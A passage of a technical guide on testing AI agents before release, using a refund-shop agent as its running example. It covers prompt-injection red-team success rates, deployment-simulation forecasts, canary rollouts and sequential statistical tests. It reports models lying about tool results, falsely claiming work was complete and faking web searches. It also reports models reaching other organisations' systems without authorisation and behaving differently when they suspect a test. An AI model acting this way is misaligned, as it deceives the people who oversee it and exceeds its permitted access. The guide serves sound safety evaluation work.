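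| Test | Attempts per scenario | Claude Fable 5.1 | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, older attacker | 200 | 9.26% of attempts; 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.68% of attempts; 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Coding, newer attacker | 200 | 56.87%; 38 of 40 | 90.93%; 40 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07%; 2 of 14 | 0.18%; 1 of 14 |
| Using a browser | 10 | 2.64%; 10 of 110 | 2.09%; 7 of 110 |

In the coding tests, Opus 5 looks safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker and much less safe against the newer one. Both attackers are versions of Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, and were trained on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage real attackers rarely have. Anthropic regards the newer version as a stress test rather than an estimate of real-world risk. The extra detectors cut the newer attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 56.87% of attempts to 12.80%,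 but it still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

The coding results also show why a team must test the whole agent. When a filter for dangerous cybersecurity requests stops Fable 5.1 from answering, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. All the newer attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filter may have diverted the most dangerous requests. If the shop's agent switches to a cheaper model at busy times, the red team needs to attack that model too.

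The card also reports results on a Gray Swan benchmark built from attacks that worked in its competitions. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1 and 4.8% against Opus 5. The rate was 9.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most robust of the other companies' models, and between 24% and 53% for most of the others. Differences in safeguards may explain part of this gap, because the Claude models ran with Anthropic's standard filters and Anthropic does not know what protections the other models had.

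### Repeated attempts and the rule of three

A low success rate per attempt can hide a high risk, because attackers can keep trying. The pass@k formula applies here too, except that a success now means a successful attack. If an attack on the shop's agent works once in 1,000 attempts, an attacker who opens 1,000 sessions has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Repeated attack attempts are not independent, so it is better to measure the success rate after several different numbers of attempts than to calculate it from one measurement. VentureBeat reported such measurements from the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Against an agent that operates a computer through its screen, without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, it would have reached almost exactly 100%. Attacks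 probably kept failing in some scenarios and succeeded quickly in others. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier competition with almost 2,000 participants, in which the rate rose more steeply. On a selected set of attacks, models broke the rules in 20–60% of scenarios after one attempt, and most models did so in nearly all scenarios after ten.

If no attack succeeds, the 3/n limit from ordinary testing applies. It is known as the rule of three, and a short calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose 300 independent attempts all fail. If the true success rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

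(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

300 × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/300, or 1%. Zero successes in 300 attempts is therefore compatible with a success rate of 1%. At that rate, another 300 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

The rule also assumes that future attempts will resemble the ones in the test. That can be reasonable for customers who make honest mistakes, but a determined attacker chooses inputs, learns from failures and repeats whatever works. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 5 with reasoning switched off, the older coding attacker succeeded in 0.15% of 8,000 attempts, which would have a margin of error of about 0.1 percentage points if the attempts were independent. The newer attacker succeeded in 40.30% of attempts on the same scenarios, which more testing with the older attacker would not have revealed.

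Nasr and colleagues write that an evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken". The shop can report that two outside testers with full knowledge of its prompt and tools made 2,000 attempts over a week and caused none of the forbidden outcomes. It should not claim from this that attacks succeed less than 0.15% of the time. The people who approve the release can then decide whether the testing was sufficient and which findings should block the launch.

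### Turning a finding into a regression test

Suppose a tester hides an instruction in an attached receipt and the shop's agent sends a refund to the tester's account. To make this a permanent test, the team saves the receipt and conversation and runs them in its usual test setup. The test fails if the stand-in payment service records a refund to any account but the original one. The team first runs the test on the vulnerable version to confirm that it fails there, then runs it repeatedly on the fixed version. If the original attack worked half the time, one passing run proves little, but the vulnerable version would pass five in a row only about 3% of the time.

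The team should add variations with different wording. It should also add an ordinary receipt that qualifies for a refund, to catch an agent that has learned to reject every attachment.

A test built on known attacks can become outdated even though the agent still passes it. Developers may train or adjust the agent until it resists those attacks but remains vulnerable to new ones. Nasr and colleagues examined MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injections. Its reported attack success rate was 2% on a fixed benchmark, but their adaptive search reached 96%.

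A new model can also make old attacks useless as tests. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the competition, those that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44–81% of the time on the other models. A team should therefore collect attacks on the most robust version of its agent.

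Public attack benchmarks need updating for the same reason. In July 2026, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attacks on Opus 5 in the Gray Swan benchmark succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In Anthropic's September card, which covered nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, the figure was 4.8%. The new attacks probably account for much of the increase, although the test's filter settings also changed. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, likewise concluded from its own tests that evaluations need to adapt as developers fix known weaknesses.

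The shop can keep the receipt test for as long as the agent reads attachments, because a failure would show that an old weakness had returned. It also needs to search for new weaknesses whenever it changes the model, adds a tool or lets the agent read a new kind of content.

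## Forecasting live behaviour from recorded traffic

A team needs real customer requests to estimate how often an agent will take a harmful action in ordinary use, which red teaming does not measure. Before release, the team can run the candidate on these requests through a replay, a shadow run or a deployment simulation.

### Three ways to use real requests

In a replay, the team runs the candidate on past requests from its logs. In a shadow run, the harness copies live requests to the candidate while the incumbent serves the customer. The customer never sees the candidate's answer, and the harness intercepts the candidate's actions. A deployment simulation is a replay designed to produce a forecast. The team has the candidate regenerate responses to a representative sample of recorded conversations, measures the rate of each kind of misbehaviour and uses these rates to predict behaviour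 after release.

| Method | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Logs detailed enough to rebuild each request, and stand-ins for the tools | Old requests may not resemble next month's |
| Shadow run | A second model run for every copied request, and a block on actions | Running it on all traffic roughly doubles the computing cost |
| Deployment simulation | A representative sample of logs, simulated tools and graders checked against people | The sample may contain no rare failures |

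The refund shop could replay 100,000 sessions, which is five days of traffic. A candidate as safe as the incumbent would misdirect about 50 refunds, and one that made this error twice as often would misdirect about 100. Chance would rarely move either count by more than 20, so the shop could tell the two candidates apart, which it could not do with its suite of 500 tasks.

Shadowing the same five days would take about as much computing as the replay, but the shop could run the replay overnight and reuse the sessions for its next candidate. Shadowing 5% of traffic would take less, but at 1,000 sessions a day even the incumbent would misdirect a refund only once every two days. A shadow run has the advantage of testing the candidate under current conditions, including outages, new products and real delays.

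None of the methods shows how customers would respond to the candidate. If the incumbent asked for an order number and the candidate asks for an email address, the customer's recorded reply no longer fits. One solution is to restart the candidate at every turn from the incumbent's recorded conversation. But then the candidate never faces its own earlier mistakes, so the replay can miss errors that build up over a session.

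### Keeping the candidate's actions from taking effect

If the incumbent and a shadow candidate could both use the payment tool, some customers would get two refunds. The candidate could also leak data or damage records. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues point out in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms the test is meant to forecast.

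A simulation needs a technical block on access to real systems, because telling the model that it is in a simulation is not enough. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models were told that they had no internet access. A configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet, and they gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In another test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, had deliberately left internet access on. Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). These were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, so they can't show how often a customer-service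 agent would act this way.

The shop should therefore give the candidate no credentials for the payment service, and send the candidate's payment calls to the stand-in used in offline tests. It should also block connections to outside sites, since even a request to read a web page can reveal a customer's address to whoever runs the site.

Reading live data can also distort the test. If the incumbent has already paid a refund when the shadow candidate looks up the order, the candidate will see a completed refund and correctly decline to pay. The shop would then record a difference between the versions that is unrelated to their quality. To avoid this, the candidate needs the order records as they stood before the incumbent acted.

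### OpenAI's five steps

OpenAI published its five-step method for deployment simulation in June 2026. Williams and colleagues tested it with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

1. Sample conversations. The team picks user messages at random from recent traffic, keeps each conversation up to and including the chosen message, and deletes the rest. The part that remains is the prefix.
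2. Generate new responses. The candidate answers each prefix in an environment as close to the live one as possible.
3. Look for new problems. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that the team does not yet track.
4. Make the forecast. The team adds any new kinds to its list, fixes a grader for each category and counts. If 20 of 100,000 responses contain a given misbehaviour, the forecast is 20 per 100,000.
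5. Check the forecast after release. The team runs the same graders on the new model's live traffic. It checks whether it missed any kind of misbehaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction and how far off the numbers were.

Random sampling matters because a set of hard prompts gives little information about how often people send such prompts. Keeping the graders unchanged prevents the team from redefining failure after it sees the results. But if a grader misses the same failures before and after release, the forecast failure rate can match the measured one even though both are too low, so people still need to check the graders.

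The method regenerates only one response per conversation. In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns. That finding may not hold for agents that take hundreds of steps.

For GPT-5.4, the study tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. The other nine included lying about tool results, claiming unfinished work was complete, and reasoning about being in a test.

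The researchers tested the third step on one known problem, "calculator hacking", which GPT-5.1 had introduced. The model used its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched the web. When the researchers later ran the audit on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, they found the behaviour, so OpenAI could have learned of it before the release. This result is encouraging, but it is only one case, and the behaviour was fairly common.

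An audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect anything that appeared at least ten times. A behaviour that affects 1 in 35,000 responses would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If the assumption is right, the audit is good evidence against new problems more common than 1 in 35,000. It provides little evidence about rarer ones.

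### Where the forecasts worked

The simulations were good at predicting whether a type of harmful content would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared them with OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a test built from real prompts that had caused earlier models to misbehave. Across three model changes, there were 13 cases in which the live rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulations predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts did so in 7 (54%).

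The two methods differed in only five of those cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three involved extremist content, for which the hard prompts showed a rate of zero for every model and so predicted no change. The sample is small, but it suggests that hard prompts can become saturated, as benchmarks do. Across all 20 categories, including those the hard prompts do not cover, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of large changes 84% of the time.

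Forecasts of the exact rate were more uneven. The table gives four examples, in cases per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The first forecast correctly predicted that lies about tools would triple, which would have been useful to anyone deciding whether to release GPT-5.4. The last two would have misled them by predicting large decreases in behaviours that became more common.

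Across 60 combinations of category and release, forecasts and live rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others. Forecasts can put them in roughly the right order and still be several times too high or too low for each one.

### Where the forecasts failed

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one. Deployment simulation did not beat that assumption overall. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast by how probable it made the live results. If a forecast gives a misbehaviour rate of p, and graders find K cases in N live responses, the penalty is:

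−(K × ln p + (N − K) × ln(1 − p)) / N

A lower penalty is better. The simulation had the lower penalty in 11 of 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly higher. The statistical test gave no evidence of an advantage (p = 0.66).

Three categories largely decided that average. Compared with the old rate, the simulation was much more accurate on lying about tools, but its loss on fabricated facts slightly outweighed that gain, and it was also much less accurate on calculator hacking. Among the 11 categories where the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation came closer than the old rate in 8. That comparison favours the simulation because it leaves out the categories where assuming no change works well, and nobody knows before a release which those will be.

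The comparison with hard prompts also needs caution. The researchers registered their first forecasts before GPT-5.4's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had seen the live results. They later found and corrected two errors, both of which had favoured their method. The corrected forecasts beat the hard prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers do not treat this as confirmation because they had already seen the live results when they made the corrections.

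The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, which was 21 times as common as predicted. To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues compared three rates for GPT-5.4:

- its rate in live use;
- its rate when it answered prefixes from its own live conversations again;
- its rate when it answered prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, which was the original forecast.

The first two rates involve the same model and the same kind of traffic, so a large gap between them means the replay environment differs from the live one. A gap between the last two comes from the change in conversations. Most of the largest errors came from the environment. Without the differences between the replay and live environments, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the software they used to generate responses differed from the live system, and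 they have since addressed this.

Before it trusts any forecast, the shop can run the same check by replaying the incumbent on its own traffic and seeing whether about 1 session in 2,000 produces a misdirected refund. If none do, the replay is missing whatever causes the error, and a clean result for the candidate would not show that it avoids the error.

Traffic also changes over time. In the typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within a release than from one release to the next. Updates to the system prompt may explain some of this variation. Williams and colleagues sampled from a long period to cover more kinds of use, but later concluded that the most recent traffic might have given better forecasts. Even recent traffic can't include requests that only a new tool will make possible.

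Simulations usually miss very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of 1 million. A team could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this in its estimate, but it would first have to know which conversations are risky. Red teaming is still the better way to look for rare disasters.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

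Replaying a chat response is relatively easy because the conversation contains most of what the model needs. Replaying a coding agent's task is harder because the agent might read files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times, and each result depends on the state of systems that have since changed.

Williams and colleagues studied this problem with about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by the company's own employees. When the candidate called a tool, another language model produced the response. They gave this simulator four aids:

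- The original run: if the candidate makes the same call as the old model, the simulator can return the recorded result, including any error.
- The code from the time of the run: the simulator can execute many commands in a sealed copy instead of guessing their results.
- Past tool responses: a searchable collection of calls and results from other conversations shows what each tool normally returns.
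- Read-only services: the simulator can look up information on a network without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers gave GPT-5.4 the same beginning of a run with two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four. A rate of 50% would mean it could not tell the endings apart.

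This is a large improvement, though a more capable judge might still notice differences, and the researchers had adjusted the simulator over eight rounds against versions of this judge. A realistic tool response can also be wrong. For a misspelt customer field, a simulator might return "customer not found", while the shop's real order lookup can return somebody else's record. The replay would look realistic but omit the cause of the misdirected refunds. The shop should run its real lookup code on a copy of the old database and simulate only the services it can't copy.

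The original run is also less useful when the candidate takes a very different route from the old model. A team should therefore record how often the simulator had to invent a response, and trust the results from those runs less.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested, which may change its behaviour. Replayed traffic contains fewer clues that it is a test than an artificial test does.

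Williams and colleagues measured the difference by giving complete traces to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asking it whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled about 99–100% of the traces from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Many of the tests were recognisable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that it mistook for tests often came from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

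A model that can spot a test when asked may not consider whether it is being tested while it works. The researchers therefore also used a monitor to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The monitor found such statements in 26.8% of traces from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developers' aims), but in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones.

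Newer models can also be very suspicious in tests. In one of the institute's tests covered in AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings. Anthropic looked in the model's internal activity for signs that it also acted on this possibility, and in 43% of the company's audit transcripts it found awareness of a test that was connected to a concrete choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company gives little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

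Agents can do better or worse in tests than in live use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar live situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed the results substantially, and a false purpose moved them in the opposite direction from the true one.

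*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which a single sentence told models that their environment was part of a benchmark that measured agent behaviour. With that sentence, the share of runs in which Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share only fell from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from one artificial environment. It may still fit Hsu and Arnesen's finding, because the sentence partly reveals what the benchmark measures.

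Details in a replay can also reveal that it isn't live, for instance if every invented customer is called Test User or the stand-in payment tool always replies instantly. The shop can repeat the check on GPT-5.2 by asking a model to separate replayed traces from live ones, then removing any clues it uses.

Searching a model's reasoning for signs of awareness works only if the model writes down what it is considering. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models are weakening. A low rate of written suspicion may therefore become less reassuring. The same problem affects any grader that needs the model's reasoning to recognise a lie.

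### Public conversations for outside evaluators

Researchers outside an AI company rarely have access to its logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a substitute, WildChat, which is a public dataset of a million ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Volunteers shared their chats in return for free access to ChatGPT.

The researchers took about 100,000 WildChat conversations, regenerated the last response with five OpenAI models and compared the rates of problems with those in live traffic. Forecasts were usually within a factor of about 11 of the live rate, which is far too imprecise for a release decision but can separate common problems from very rare ones. The test also revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the live one, even though the models in the original conversations did not do this. In a related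 comparison by Williams and colleagues, the average error was 2.4-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with recent private traffic. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Forecast errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools or claiming unfinished work was complete, as in the other categories. WildChat contains few long tasks with tools, and about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

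Public data does allow comparisons between companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge the responses. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's automated tool for testing alignment, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Petri uses invented scenarios about serious misconduct, so the agreement may mean that ordinary chats reveal something about serious risks. Or both methods may mostly measure common faults, such as making things up. Sheahan and Carroll don't settle which explanation is right, and they note that an OpenAI judge might favour OpenAI's models.

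WildChat could help the shop choose a model, but it contains no refund sessions, so the shop still needs its own logs.

### Consent and privacy

Customers write to the shop to get a refund, and may not expect their messages to become test material. The logs can contain names, addresses and details of purchases. A replay copies this information into another system, which a different company may run if the candidate uses a new supplier's model. Before replaying the logs, the shop needs to check that its agreement with customers covers this use.

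For its ChatGPT study, OpenAI used only conversations from people who allowed it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats and business accounts, automatically removed account details and other identifying information, and published only overall rates. WildChat's volunteers explicitly agreed to have their conversations published without identifying details.

Because these protections remove some conversations, OpenAI's estimates best describe the traffic that remained. OpenAI also excluded conversations with attached files for technical reasons. If the shop did the same, its replay would contain no receipts with hidden instructions, even if many customers had received them from fraudsters. The shop should list its exclusions beside every forecast and test the excluded cases separately.

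Removing personal details can also break the replay. If the shop deletes the customer's name from a message but leaves it in the order database, the candidate can't find the order. It is better to replace each name, address and account number with an invented one, and use the same replacement throughout. If a detail is misspelled in the original, its replacement must be misspelled too, since misspellings can lead to misdirected refunds. The shop should also restrict access to the traces and delete them on a fixed date, since even a message without a name can describe a purchase that identifies the buyer.

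## Releasing to a small share of traffic and rolling back

A canary release gives a candidate to a small share of customers to test how they respond and whether it works with the live payment system. A replay can't test either. Google reports that new program versions and configuration changes trigger most of the incidents in its services, so it makes sense to limit how many people a change can affect at first.

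### Setting up the canary

While the canary group uses the candidate, a control group should use the incumbent. If a team switched everybody at once, it would have to compare the results with those from an earlier week, and traffic changes over time for reasons unrelated to the agent. If the shop released its candidate just after a holiday sale, many difficult refund requests could make the candidate look worse than it is.

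The team also needs separate figures for each group. In Google's example, a canary receives 5% of traffic and fails 20% of its requests. The problem is obvious in the canary's own error rate, but the error rate for the whole service rises by only one percentage point, which the team could mistake for normal variation.

Each customer should stay in the same group until the canary ends. Otherwise the candidate might ask a customer for an email address and the incumbent might receive the reply. *A Sticky Situation*, Tucker's talk about releases at Netflix, calls canaries with fixed groups "sticky". The shop can use a formula that turns each account number into a number from 0 to 99, and give the candidate to customers whose number is 0. It should change the formula for each release so that the same customers don't always get new versions first.

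A session should stay on the version it started with. A new version that took over halfway would have to continue the old version's plan, which might include calls to tools the new one doesn't have. Anthropic runs old and new versions of its multi-agent research system side by side and shifts traffic gradually, because some agents are always partway through a task. It calls this a rainbow deployment. The shop can record the model, prompt, tools and settings at the start of each session and keep them unchanged until the session closes.

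A canary must also last longer than the agent's tasks. If a coding agent usually works for six hours, a one-hour canary will include only the runs that ended early.

The team should choose its metrics and stop rules before the canary starts, so that the results can't influence the choice. Google suggests using at most a dozen metrics, ranked by how well they indicate problems that users would notice. Each extra metric raises the chance of a false alarm. With 12 independent metrics that each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 46%. AWS's *Implement CI/CD pipelines tailored to agentic system deployment* recommends basing the first thresholds on the current version's performance and tightening them as the agent builds a track record.

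The shop might write these rules.

| What the shop sees | What it does |
|---|---|
| A refund to the wrong account | Pauses the canary until a person has read the trace |
| 11 or more unfinished sessions among the first 50 | Rolls back automatically |
| Payment errors or waiting times above a fixed limit in either group | Pauses the canary and investigates both versions |
| Too few sessions to judge | Keeps the canary at its current size |

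The 50-session rule can catch a serious failure in about six hours with 1% of traffic. If the completion rate is still 90%, there is a 1% chance of 11 or more unfinished sessions. If it has dropped to 70%, the chance is 92%. But the rule would catch a drop to 85% only 12% of the time, so detecting smaller drops requires an A/B test.

The fixed limits on payment errors and waiting times apply to both groups because the groups share databases and other services. A candidate that floods the order database with queries could slow down the incumbent too, so the two groups would look similar even though both had become worse.

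If the candidate passes, the shop gives it more traffic in stages.

| Share of traffic | Sessions a day | Minimum wait | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 1 day | Find crashes and failed payments |
| 5% | 1,000 | 7 days | Look for misdirected refunds over a full week |
| 25% | 5,000 | 2 days | Check costs and waiting times under heavier load |
| 100% | 20,000 | None | Keep monitoring, with the incumbent ready to return |

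Engineers call the minimum wait a soak period. It should include busy hours, because some faults only appear under heavy load. It should also allow for the time errors take to surface. If customers usually wait three days before reporting a missing refund, a one-day stage will end before most of the reports arrive. The shop can shorten that delay by checking every refund against the customer's payment records each night.

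Google strongly advises running one canary at a time, because overlapping canaries can distort each other's results.

### Increasing permissions in stages

The harm a new version can do depends on what it is allowed to do as well as how many customers it serves. IMDA, Singapore's digital regulator, says an agent's risk depends partly on the scope of its actions, whether they are reversible and how independently it works. IMDA's framework also calls for gradual deployment based on risk, with alert thresholds and failsafes, according to Conventus Law. CISA (2026), the American cybersecurity agency, and five other agencies published similar guidance in May 2026. They tell organisations to start with low-risk, non-sensitive tasks before giving agents more autonomy, TechInformed reports.

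A team can raise an agent's permissions in four steps.

| Permission | What the refund agent does | What the shop can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Read only | Looks up orders and explains the refund policy | Whether it finds the right order |
| Propose | Suggests a refund that a staff member then makes | Whether it chooses the right amount and account |
| Act after confirmation | Prepares the payment and sends it once a person approves | Whether its payment calls work |
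| Act alone | Sends the payment | Whether the whole process works without help |

Having staff confirm refunds lets the shop count the wrong ones before it pays them. If staff spend one minute on each of the 1,000 daily sessions in the 5% stage, the work takes about 17 hours a day. The shop can staff that for a week but probably not permanently.

Staff may also stop looking carefully. If the candidate proposes the wrong account once in 500 sessions, an employee who reviews 200 sessions a day will see a wrong one about every two and a half days. The shop can measure how well this safeguard works by adding a few deliberately wrong proposals for test accounts and counting how many the staff reject.

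A new version shouldn't automatically get the current version's permissions. Even if the current version has handled a million refunds, that record is weak evidence of how a new version with a different model will behave. The shop could require confirmation for the new version's refunds at 1% and 5% of traffic, then let it issue small refunds without confirmation before it does the same with large ones.

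### How long a rare error takes to appear

Suppose the candidate sends refunds to the wrong account in 1 in 500 sessions, four times the incumbent's rate of 1 in 2,000. After a full release, it would misdirect 40 refunds a day instead of 10. A 1% canary gives it 200 sessions a day, so the chance of at least one wrong refund on the first day is:

1 − (499/500)^200 ≈ 33%

The shop therefore has a 67% chance of seeing no errors. By the rule of three, it needs about 3 × 500 = 1,500 sessions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one, which takes seven to eight days with a canary this size. A canary that lasts a few hours is very unlikely to catch an error this rare.

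One wrong refund doesn't prove that the rate has risen, because even the incumbent would have a 53% chance of misdirecting at least one refund in 1,500 sessions. The shop should still pause the rollout and read the trace, since the cause may be obvious. If the shortened prompt omits the instruction to confirm the customer's name, the team has good reason to roll back after a single error.

If the trace is unclear, the shop can decide whether to roll back by counting errors. Suppose it rolls back at the third wrong refund within 1,500 sessions. A candidate with the incumbent's error rate would trigger a rollback about 4% of the time, but one with four times that rate would trigger it only 58% of the time. If the shop instead rolls back at the fifth wrong refund within 4,000 sessions, it would catch the worse candidate 90% of the time, with a false alarm rate of about 5%. The 4,000 sessions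 take 20 days at 1% of traffic or four days at 5%.

The shop stops at the fifth error at either canary size, so the larger canary doesn't necessarily cause more harm in total, but it causes more errors before anyone reacts. If the shop takes a day to discover a wrong refund, the bad candidate will misdirect about two more in that time at 5% of traffic and 0.4 at 1%.

For errors that a replay can reproduce, 100,000 recorded sessions give much better evidence than a small canary. The canary is more useful for finding faults that the replay misses, such as those caused by a difference between the stand-in and the real payment service.

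### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The shop can check its count of wrong refunds as often as it likes, because the false alarm rate already covers the whole set of sessions. With most standard statistical tests, the chance of finding a difference when none exists stays at 5% only if the team collects a fixed amount of data and tests it once. If the team checks every day and stops at the first significant result, each check adds another chance of a false alarm.

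Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated how quickly this risk grows.

| Tests at the 5% level | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 100 | 37% |

Five separate experiments would have a 23% chance of at least one false alarm. Looking five times at one experiment carries less risk because each look includes the earlier data. With unlimited looks, a false alarm becomes certain.

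A team that plans how many times it will check the results can use a stricter threshold for each check. For five checks, Pocock's threshold is 1.58%, which brings the overall risk of a false positive back to 5%. In his example, a trial of two drug combinations for lymphoma, the fifth analysis found a difference that was significant at the 5% level but not at the stricter threshold, so he called the result interesting but inconclusive.

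To catch faults in canaries early, Netflix developers repeatedly ran statistical tests designed to be run only once. In *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022) simulated 100 canaries in which the two versions were identical. They ran each test after every new pair of observations, up to 5,000 observations per version. Two standard tests raised false alarms in 64 and 57 of the simulations, while their new test raised none.

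The new test is anytime-valid, so its false alarm rate stays below the chosen limit however often the team checks the results and whenever it stops. In two real canaries, the test took 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly and 11 seconds to detect that some weren't starting. Netflix's earlier method would have needed at least 30 minutes. These canaries collected data very quickly, so the shop can't expect similar speed from 200 sessions a day.

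The Netflix test compares the full distribution of results instead of just the averages. This would help catch a new version of an agent that keeps the typical waiting time the same but makes a few customers wait ten minutes. The team also sets a tolerance in advance and ends the test once it is confident that any difference is smaller than that. Without this rule, a canary of two equally good versions might never end.

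For rare errors, Lindon and Malek (2020), in *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data*, offer a simpler test. Suppose the canary gets a share s of the sessions. If both versions are equally safe, each wrong refund has probability s of coming from the canary. After a wrong refunds in the canary and b in the control group, one version of their formula gives this score:

score = [a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!] / [s^a × (1 − s)^b]

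The score is the probability of the data under one assumption divided by its probability under another. The numerator is based on every possible split of the errors between the versions being equally likely in advance, and the denominator on the versions being equally safe. The score starts at 1 and rises when the errors fit the numerator's assumption better.

If the versions are equally safe, the score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game, because its expected value after the next error always equals its current value. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. The shop can therefore update the score after every error and stop if it reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

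Suppose the shop gives the candidate 5% of sessions and finds 9 wrong refunds in the canary and 43 in the control group. If the two versions were equally safe, the shop would expect only two or three of the 52 errors to occur in the canary. The score is 24, so the shop should roll back. With 8 canary errors, the score would be 7 and the canary could continue. At an error rate of 1 in 500, the candidate would take about four and a half days to produce 9 errors.

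This test doesn't require knowing the incumbent's error rate or assuming that it stays constant. If a sale doubles the number of wrong refunds in both groups, the expected split between the groups stays the same. Netflix used this method to detect, in less than a second, a bug that affected about 60% of devices. The shop can also apply it to the number of sessions in each group to check that the canary is receiving 5% of traffic.

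Allowing looks at any time widens the margin. After 1,000 observations of one version, the formula in the earlier Netflix paper gives a margin of 8.7 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for a single planned look. Adjusting for how each device performed before the update can offset some of this. When Lindon, Ham and colleagues (2024) did so in *Anytime-Valid Inference in Linear Models and Regression-Adjusted Causal Inference*, Netflix's tests needed half as many samples on average.

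Spotify's *Choosing a Sequential Testing Framework* argues for group sequential tests, which build on Pocock's approach. In its simulations with 14 looks at the data, these tests detected a real effect 90–93% of the time when the team had correctly predicted the final sample size. Anytime-valid tests detected it 67–72% of the time, and simply dividing the 5% significance threshold by 14 detected it 75% of the time.

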